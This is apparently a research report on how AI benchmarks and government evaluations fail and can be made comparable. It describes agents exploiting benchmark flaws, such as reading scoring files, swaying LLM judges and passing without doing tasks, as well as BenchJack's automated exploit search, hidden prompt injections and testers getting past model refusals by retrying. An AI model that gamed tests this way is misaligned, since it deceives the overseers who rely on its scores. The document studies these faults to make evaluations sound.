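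European rules have more force. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a developer to show that its model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, external validity means that it holds outside test conditions, and reproducibility means that others can obtain it again. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The duty falls on the developer and not on whoever wrote the benchmark, so a developer that relies on a public test in which 6% of the answer keys are wrong would have trouble demonstrating internal validity.

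More documents are in progress, but none is final. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a general framework on AI testing, intended to fit with current and future standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. Those standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In August 2026 NIST published a draft, NIST AI 200-2, and its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" ones. That could improve quality within each organisation, but it does little for comparability if each ends up with a different test.

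The newest draft, from 24 November 2026, is about "uplift", or how much AI helps people carry out a task compared with, say, an internet search. The "SI" in the title of NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

### What the ABC audit found

Zhu and colleagues scored ten popular open-source agent benchmarks against the checklist, giving one point for each item satisfied. The benchmarks covered programming, hacking, web use and general assistance. Where they found a fault, they designed an experiment to measure its effect. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

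According to the paper, such faults can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An overestimate of that size would turn a true score of 30% into a reported 60%. But the individual findings behind this figure measure different things. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, agents could access the scoring files, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. This is the most an agent could gain by cheating, and published SWE-Lancer scores weren't necessarily wrong by that much. The 38% that an agent scores on τ-bench by doing nothing is a similar kind of figure.

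KernelBench is more worrying in practice because its flaw produced an error in actual results without requiring any cheating. Agents taking the test write fast programs for graphics chips, and its scorer tried those programs on too narrow a range of inputs. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from another team's work, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

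### What BenchJack found

New benchmarks appear faster than people can check them by hand with a checklist. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces BenchJack, a system that automates the check by directing an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores answers, searches for flaws, and then tries to build a working exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

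The researchers drew up eight classes of flaw from past incidents:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can affect its own score |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs material that the agent controls |
| Manipulation of the judge | Text in an answer can sway a language-model judge |
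| Weak text matching | The scorer rewards keywords in place of correct answers |
| Gaps in scoring logic | An agent can meet the scoring conditions without doing the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on signals that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't need |

BenchJack built working exploits for all ten benchmarks it was run on, which ranged from 17 to 5,030 tasks, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine. It also reported 219 distinct flaws, but the working exploits are stronger evidence because that total is the tool's own count and includes flaws that nobody could exploit on their own. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task. In six of the ten benchmarks, the flaw behind the main exploit was isolation failure, trust in untrusted output, or both. A test author with only a day for checking should probably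 spend it on the boundary between the agent and the scorer, because one flaw there can invalidate the whole test, while a mistake in a single task barely changes the score.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The first round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked again, it found ways around many of the repairs, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had flaws in their basic design. If the agent and the scorer run in the same process, for instance, a patch can block one exploit but can't separate the two, so the benchmark's developers would have to rebuild it.

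On those four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), the team repeated the cycle of attack and repair for three rounds. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. But the team had picked these four because the first repairs had held, so other benchmarks would probably not improve as much. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. BenchJack and the agent making the repairs both ran on Claude Code, and a stronger model might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

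BenchJack looks for ways to cheat on a benchmark, so it cannot replace the other checks. A benchmark could pass BenchJack and still have a wrong answer key, or questions that have little to do with the ability it is meant to measure.

### Whether openness gets faults corrected

People who publish their tests often expect outsiders to find the mistakes, and sometimes outsiders do. Researchers reported errors in the answers of BIRD, a 2023 benchmark for writing database queries, and the company Arcwise published corrections to a smaller version of it in 2024. KernelBench came out in 2025, and another team reported flaws in its grading the same year. Zhu and colleagues built on that team's work to arrive at the 31-point figure. All of this depended on the code and data being public.

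SWE-bench still had serious faults more than two years after its release, despite outside scrutiny, an expert clean-up and very wide use. It came out in 2023 and became perhaps the most widely cited test of AI programming. In August 2024 OpenAI released the Verified version, for which people had checked the tests by hand. Outside researchers then found that incorrect fixes had distorted the leaderboard. Wang and colleagues report that by 2026 OpenAI had audited a sample of the Verified tasks and found flawed tests in more than half of them. BenchJack's exploit for SWE-bench depends on how the scorer handles test results, which anyone could have read in the public code.

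Publishing an audit doesn't guarantee that the faults it finds will be fixed. The ABC audit covered SWE-bench, MLE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld in 2025, and BenchJack still built working exploits for all four in 2026. The two papers may not have found the same faults. On WebArena, for example, ABC found that scores were modestly inflated, while BenchJack showed that an agent trying to exploit the test could pass almost every task because it could access the answers. Maintainers may also have known about some of the weaknesses but not had time to fix them.

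The record suggests that openness makes it possible to correct a test, but not likely that anyone will. This doesn't show that private tests are better, because both audits covered only tests whose code the researchers could read, and nobody has published a comparable audit of private ones. A secret test with a bad scorer could stay in use indefinitely, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

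Automated tools make it easier to look for faults in a test. Wang and colleagues have released BenchJack, along with a lighter version that works as an add-on to existing coding agents. An author can run it before publication, but anyone who wants a flattering score can also run it on a published benchmark. An author who relies on the public to find flaws therefore risks having them exploited before they are reported. Authors should attack their own tests before publishing them, while the design is still easy to change and there are no old scores to invalidate.

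## Running the same test in different institutions

Two laboratories can get different results from the same test, even when its answer key and scorer are sound. In autumn 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school maths questions, and their first scores differed by more than five percentage points. A benchmark usually specifies the questions and answers but leaves much of the rest of the protocol to each tester.

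### Prompts and sampling

The prompt can change a model's score by several points. In the same pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The British team gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team gave basic instructions and four worked examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team spent extra time writing detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, and it scored 82.7. Because the American team made both changes at once, nobody can tell from these results which helped more.

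Extra prompting can also fail to improve scores. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Network's 2025 tests of agents, which included two open-weight models, called E and F. On Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks, Model E averaged 67.5% with a plain prompt and about 62% with either of two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning. Across both models and a second hacking benchmark, the prompts had no statistically significant effect.

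Temperature mattered more, but only for one of the models. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different commands on Intercode, while its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that this is because the testers had also limited F to its likeliest next words, through two further settings called top_p and top_k, and had left E almost unrestricted. If so, the same temperature allowed E far more randomness than F, and matching that one number did not give the two models equal conditions. (The list of key findings in their report swaps the two models, but the detailed results consistently show E as the sensitive one.)

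South Korea's institute varied the temperature of a third model from 0 to 1 on fraud and data-leak tasks, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its 2026 guidance that answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

### Reasoning effort, attempts and token budgets

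Many newer models have a setting for reasoning effort. The International Network expects higher effort to improve scores at greater cost, especially in advanced mathematics, but none of its joint exercises measured the effect separately. The setting is also hard to match across companies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used the level labelled "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, with the same cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

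How testers combine the results of repeated attempts matters most when a model succeeds only some of the time. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded sometimes but not always on 45 tasks, and Model E on 39. Averaging gives partial credit for those tasks, while pass@10 gives full credit because it needs only one success in ten attempts.

Testers also have to decide how many answers a model may submit within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, allowed up to 999. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks they tested it on. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Such feedback is realistic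 for hacking, since an intruder can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone asking for medical advice can't tell the model whether its answer was correct.

The largest measured effects come from the token budget, the total text a model may read and write before the tester stops it. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two programming benchmarks by about 25%. In UK AISI's own suite of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Performance on health questions did not improve, because every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

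A low token limit affects results most on long tasks. UK AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first and makes the model look unable to do them. The institute also estimated the length of hacking task on which the best models succeed 80% of the time. It was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so a government that saw only the first figure would badly underestimate those models.

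A year earlier, the agent exercise had produced the opposite result. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes. Model E had run into the lower limit on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, the harder hacking benchmark, but it was mostly repeating itself. Both findings can be right, because newer models make better use of long attempts. A budget therefore can't be fixed once for all models, since a limit that was generous for the models of mid-2025 can hold back those of 2026, and will hold back the newest most.

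Testers express limits in different units. McFadyen and colleagues found published limits in tokens, turns and clock time, and had to estimate how many tokens some of them amounted to. The Network ran Cybench with a limit of 100 messages in its February 2025 exercise and 2.5 million tokens in July.

### Tools, the test machine, safeguards and providers

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect showed that a scaffold can suit some models slightly better than others. One feature to check is how the scaffold handles a long history. McFadyen and colleagues used a scaffold that replaced earlier steps with a summary once the history passed 130,000 tokens, which let the models keep working past their context limits. A scaffold without that feature would have ended many of the same attempts early.

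In the agent exercise, removing a tool lowered success rates only slightly, less than the testers expected. Without the tool for running Python, the agents ran Python from the command line, and without the command-line tools, they issued commands from within Python. But these workarounds used many more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model E's token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold. With a tight token budget, losing the tool would probably have made both models fail many more tasks.

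Faults in the test environment did more harm. One Intercode task told agents to read a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file on the machine was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the agents could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. A search for phrases such as "service unavailable" found signs of environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The search can't show whether the faults caused those failures, and a better agent might have found a way round some of them. But two institutes whose machines have different faults will get different scores from the same model.

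Internet access can also make a test too easy. US CAISI once found that it had run a benchmark with internet access when other testers had run it without.

Safeguards can lower a model's score without changing its ability, because a refusal to attempt a hacking task counts as a failure. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused tasks, and that the institute got past the refusals by retrying the tasks. An institute that allowed one attempt per task would have recorded those refusals as failures. The International Network asks evaluators to report whether safeguards were on and to describe any attempt to get round them.

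Finally, the same model may behave differently on different companies' servers. A provider may limit how much text the model can take in, store its parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or set it up wrongly. The International Network suggests running a few questions first, comparing the results with the developer's published scores, and investigating any large gap. This should catch a badly broken set-up but is less likely to catch a small fault. A gap may also arise because the developer spent longer on its prompts.

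### Identical conditions or the best conditions for each model

The International Network recommends always using the same criteria, rubric and grader to score every model, because otherwise a difference in scores may reflect differences in marking. It recommends that the conditions under which models produce their answers depend on the purpose of the test.

A company choosing a model to put behind an existing customer-service prompt should test every candidate with that prompt, because it needs to know if a model handles it badly. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid can't rely on one standard prompt. An attacker would rewrite a prompt that didn't work, so a low score from that one prompt would be weak evidence that the danger is low.

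The hard cases are tests that both compare models and try to measure how much each can do. Identical conditions cost less, can be copied by other institutions, and prevent testers from favouring a model by working harder on it. But a common set-up can suit some models better than others, as the temperature results suggest.

UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models shows why this matters for policy. It gave every model the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four and five months earlier. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt the tests to them. Any such error would make the gap between open and closed models look too wide. UK AISI presents that gap as the time defenders have to prepare,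 so they would think they had longer than they do.

The alternative is to tune the prompts, tools and settings for each model, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. But it also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and says that the methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models. A tuned score therefore depends on the tester as well as the model. If experts at one institute spend two weeks tuning a model and those at another spend an afternoon on a rival model, the scores will differ partly because of the difference in effort. Testers may also know some companies' models much better than others, and so unintentionally get better results from them.

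Neither side of this dispute has a complete answer, but testers can reduce the problem. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched token budgets across a wide range and reporting the whole curve of scores rather than a single score. The models still share a set-up, but it no longer penalises a model merely for needing more tokens than the tester allowed. They acknowledge that comparable conditions do not guarantee full elicitation, because a flat curve may mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the set-up suits it badly.

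Where the budget allows, an institute could report each model's results from both the common set-up and a tuned one, along with the hours spent on tuning. Readers could then see how much of a model's lead remains after tuning. In its protocol, UK AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot and record both failed and successful experiments, which would supply most of this information. UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of skill and money, which puts a sensible limit on tuning. If the concern is an amateur using a chatbot, a score that took a team of specialists a month to obtain is the wrong one to report.

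### Keeping some questions back from tuning

Tuning creates another problem, because a tester who tries enough prompts will find one that does well by luck. Suppose the university group tries 20 prompts on 72 of its science questions, and the model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly whichever prompt it gets. The best-scoring prompt will typically reach about 70%, and reporting that figure would overstate the model's accuracy by about ten points.

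The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets that do not overlap:

- An exploratory set, of perhaps two to five items, is for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, is for comparing prompts, settings and tools.
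- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, is for the final result. The testers do not look at it until they have finished tuning.

The university group might use sets of 4, 72 and 24 questions. When it runs the winning prompt on the 24 fresh questions, the expected score falls back to 60%, as it should.

Reporting on fewer questions makes the score less precise. With 24 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error on a score of 60% is ten percentage points, compared with about five for the full 100. The group has removed a ten-point bias, but its result could easily be ten points too high or too low. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items available for exploring and tuning is usually what matters. With a benchmark of 5,000 questions, a group can set aside 1,000 for tuning and still report results on the other 4,000.

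Agent tests rarely have that many tasks. ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, has 41, so the recommended evaluation set would contain only eight to twelve. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, is a single long task and can't be divided. For tests like these, testers could tune on a different set of similar tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final run.

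Splitting the items can also make results harder to compare between institutions. Where a benchmark comes without a split, the Network tells evaluators to make and document their own. If two institutes do this separately, they will tune and report on different questions from each other, and one may draw a harder set. Whoever publishes a shared test can prevent this by including a standard split.

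### The 2024 pilot

Government institutes have tried shared testing in three exercises of the International Network and several smaller projects. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and the Singaporean and South Korean institutes later tested whether agents leak data during office and customer-service work. The table covers the Network's exercises and the most recent British–American assessment.

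| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths (GSM8K), reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), general knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU) |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia in one language each; UK for hacking | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 safety prompts in each of ten languages; two hacking benchmarks, with Mistral Large only |
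| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two others for hacking | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK and US | Kimi K3, compared with GLM-5.2 and leading US models | ExploitBench; The Last Ones |

The pilot is still the clearest demonstration of how results diverge. On GSM8K, the maths benchmark, the American team recorded 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%, although the Singaporean and American teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The three institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the code that extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning. After the corrections,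 Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Singapore at first marked 10.1% of answers wrong, but the corrected figure was 3.8%, so the test set-up had caused more than six in ten of the recorded errors. A team working alone might well have published the uncorrected score of 89.9%, which is believable.

The institutes, which had used both Inspect and Moonshot, looked for a fault only because their scores disagreed. Identical code would have hidden it.

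Afterwards the members discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing in advance how to report negative results. They had chosen old benchmarks on which leading models already did well, which was reasonable for practising the process. But models tend to get similar scores on easy tests, and because the pilot used only one model, it could not show whether changing the protocol would alter a ranking.

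### The multilingual exercise

Before the next exercise began, the members agreed on prompts for the hacking tests. The UK ran all of those tests in Inspect, with a temperature of one and ten attempts at each task. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time on reviewing and reconciling results. It also produced only one set of scores, so the exercise could not show whether another institute would have obtained the same ones.

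The main part of the exercise tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on Moonshot. A language model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew each language checked its decisions.

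In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people found on average 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptable share in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the share in English. But the automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had accepted the response because of the warning.

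Scoring must be uniform, but using the same judge for every language did not make the scores equally reliable. In Japanese, the judge's rate of disagreement with people was larger than the difference in safety that the exercise was trying to detect. Some of those disagreements would have cancelled out, but an institute relying on the judge alone could have missed a real difference between languages or reported one that did not exist. A judge therefore needs to be checked separately in each language.

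Uniform criteria can also be wrong for some countries. Canada's reviewers, who assessed the Cantonese responses, pointed to a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping would have been lawful there and the prompt could not show whether a model would assist with infringement.

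The published results come from one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. Singapore had repeated the tests three times in English and twice in Japanese and judged the results consistent. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts themselves, in slightly different technical environments, but the other languages had no second run of this kind.

### The agent exercise

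The third exercise applied several of these lessons. Singapore used two judges instead of one and hid their decisions from the human reviewers, who had been able to see such decisions in the previous round. Besides a pass or fail, reviewers recorded details such as whether the agent had invented facts and whether its actions matched its stated reasoning.

Agents were harder to judge than chatbots. The better automated judge disagreed with humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In some cases an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges marked it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task. The team also had to rewrite the judges' instructions during the exercise, because the first version described only ways to fail.

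The larger model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one on about 23%. As France's institute pointed out, these averages are hard to interpret because a pass means different things on different tasks. For example, an agent should refuse to make a fake passport, but it should not refuse to read a file just because it contains a hidden malicious instruction.

Translation made comparison harder still. A tool might fail because a task gave a name in Farsi and the matching tool had it only in English. Canada's reviewers noticed that when the user's own request was harmless, the agents were better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents were less able to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi. If they were right, the score reflected a lack of competence rather than safety, and it will get worse as the models improve.

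In the hacking part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched. Each then varied different settings, which together covered temperature, tokens, tools and prompts. Most of these settings had little effect, and the choice of benchmark had the greatest. These results are only partly reassuring, because the team tested just two models and two alternative prompts, and its margins of error were still wide after ten attempts at each task.

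Seah and colleagues recommended that testers try a range of settings on a few typical tasks before the full run, set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and make sure that agents have what they need to finish every task. The first recommendation allows for the possibility that different models may need different settings, whereas the previous exercise used uniform prompts.

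### The assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes had a more urgent purpose in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company unconnected with the Moonshot software, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it in August.

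Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

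The institutes deliberately made the conditions unequal in one respect by switching off the American closed models' system-level safeguards, to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Switching the safeguards off fits the Network's rule, because the purpose was to compare abilities, which refusals would have hidden. A university that ran the same public benchmark on the public versions of the American models, which have their safeguards on, would probably meet refusals and record lower scores, even if it copied everything else carefully.

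The evidence on Kimi K3 is also limited. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only a selection of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so they give it a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so another institute could easily have reported that Kimi K3 had never completed the attack.

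### What the exercises could not show

Only the pilot published separate scores from several institutes for the same model on the same test. Later exercises mostly divided the work, either by having one institute run the tests while others translated and reviewed, or by having each institute vary a different setting. The agent exercise reports its hacking results by model and setting, not by institute, and the Kimi K3 assessment gives one joint result for each test. Dividing the work used small teams efficiently and probably improved the methods. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes better methods as the main aim of the agent exercise, ahead of ranking models.

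Nobody has published how far apart two competent institutes' results would be if they separately tested the same model on a long hacking task, although governments rely on such tests more than on tests of school maths. There is also no evidence on whether two institutes would rank several models in the same order. The final results in the pilot agreed after weekly meetings and joint debugging, so the gap before the corrections is a better guide to what happens when an institute works alone.

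A direct test would be simple to design. Three institutes would receive the same benchmark and the same five models, write down their protocols in advance, run the tests without consulting one another, and publish their scores before comparing logs. Computing need not be prohibitively expensive. UK AISI puts a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, ten attempts per model at each institute, or 150 in total, would cost about $13,000. Staff time would probably cost far more, and each institute would have to accept that the comparison might show its score to be wrong.

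## Reporting results so that others can compare and check them

The three institutes in the 2024 pilot showed one another their code and logs, so they could explain why their maths scores differed. Most people who want to check a result have only the published report, which may be little more than a number. For example, Meta's open model LLaMA 65B has been reported as scoring both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation frameworks, which nobody could have worked out from the two scores alone.

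### What a second team needs

The government institutes have published two overlapping lists of what evaluators should record or disclose, one in the NAAIMES guide and one in the Canadian post from ISED. The table applies both lists to the university group's test of 100 science questions, using invented details.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare models for graduate students, who usually ask a question once |
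| Model | The exact version, the company whose servers ran it, and whether safeguards were on |
| Protocol | The questions (or a description of them), prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, length limit, tools and number of attempts |
| Code | The versions of the framework and the test, with the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code |
| Scoring | How the code finds the chosen letter, and how the group combines repeated attempts |
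| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval, and what it covers |
| Limits | English only; no laboratory work; some questions may have leaked |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer of one of the models paid for the computing |

The purpose of an evaluation affects how readers should interpret the rest of the report. ISED contrasts a user who asks once with an attacker who rephrases the same request hundreds of times, and a score that describes the user's experience may be useless for predicting the attacker's success. Evaluators should also give the date of the questions, because some answers change, as with ISED's example, "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?"

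If a language model marks the answers, a second team needs that model's version, its prompt and the results of any human checks. It also needs to know which settings the first team tried and rejected. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep these records. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a prompt was the first team's only attempt or the best of twenty. If some part would be dangerous to publish, the team can describe it and say that it is withholding the details.

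### What transcripts add

A score records only how each attempt ended. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from 13 models on the airline section of τ-bench, the customer-service test on which an agent could score 38% by doing nothing. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language-model judges then read the transcripts and the official answers, without seeing the original marks, and decided whether the agents deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

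The researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Agents passed an average of 20.8% of the full set and 40.0% of the sound tasks on all five attempts. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, so the faulty half of the test had contributed almost nothing but failures. But the search was designed to find faults that lower scores, so the 40.0% may still include passes that agents didn't earn.

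The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same overall, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same faults. They propose a public register of known problems with each benchmark, and want developers and benchmark creators to release transcripts by default, after removing private details and limiting access where necessary. Critics could object that this is expensive and that the language models used to scan transcripts make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the method is imperfect, but argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than paying for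 extra runs.

### When a subset of transcripts is enough

Few readers will go through thousands of long transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff at UK AISI, US CAISI, METR and elsewhere, suggests ways to choose which ones to read. Reviewers can sample at random and also pick out successes with suspiciously few steps, failures close to a limit, and tasks on which a model's results varied between attempts. The guide is about reviewing transcripts, but much of its reasoning also applies to publishing them.

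Outsiders can estimate how common a behaviour is from a random subset of transcripts. If they find no cheating in 60 randomly chosen successful attempts, they can be 95% confident that the rate among all successes is below about 5%. If they find none in 300, the limit falls to about 1%, which would be enough to show that cheating did not produce most of a ten-point lead. But some behaviour matters even if it happens once in a thousand attempts, such as an agent trying to escape its sandbox. To check for that, outsiders need all the transcripts, or at least a way to search them.

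Transcripts that a team picked because they look odd illustrate faults well but can't show how common those faults are. The team should therefore publish its selection rule, which also reassures readers that it didn't choose the most flattering examples.

A summary of a keyword search is a poor substitute for the transcripts. In an example from the guide, the testers looked for refusals in transcripts of hacking tests by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few, but reading the transcripts turned up other clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword.

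### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model answers 83 of the 100 science questions correctly. The standard error is the square root of 0.83 × 0.17 / 100, or about 3.8 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 76% to 90%. ISED gives the interval as 74% to 89%, which matches Wilson's formula, a more reliable method for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. If the group repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the model's true accuracy on such questions.

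Suppose a second model scores 87. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 100, or about 5 points. The 95% interval for the second model's lead runs from about −6 to +14 points. Because this interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that the second model is better, though it may well be.

To plan a test that could, the group has to choose two error rates. It might accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference between equal models (the significance level), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point difference (the power). These choices correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of questions needed for each model is then:

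(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.04² ≈ 1,250

Detecting a difference of two points instead of four would take roughly four times as many questions. Many agent tests have fewer than 100 tasks, so small gaps on their leaderboards are weak evidence about which model is better.

ISED warns readers not to rank two models whose confidence intervals overlap. This rule is safe but too strict, and it is better to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the scores. For example, with 1,000 questions per model, the intervals for scores of 83% and 87% are about 81–85% and 85–89%, which overlap slightly. But the difference is 2.5 times its standard error, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the models were equally good.

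### Why the same questions give a sharper comparison

The figure of 1,250 assumes that one model's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. But when both models answer the same questions, they tend to fail on the same hard ones and succeed on the same easy ones. The gap between their scores comes only from the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and the fewer of these there are, the less chance affects the gap.

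| Only the weaker model is right | Only the stronger model is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% (unrelated mistakes) | 14.8% | about 1,250 |
| 3% | 7% | about 480 |
| 0% | 4% | about 190 |

The stronger model leads by four points in every row. Even the last row, where it correctly answers every question that the weaker model does, requires more than 100 questions. In that case, the models would disagree on only four questions in the university group's test, all in the stronger model's favour. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

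To make this calculation, a reader needs both models' results on each question. If a report gives only "83%", the reader has to use the weaker comparison, even if both teams used the same questions. The group can avoid this without revealing the questions by publishing a table that lists each question's number and whether the model answered it correctly.

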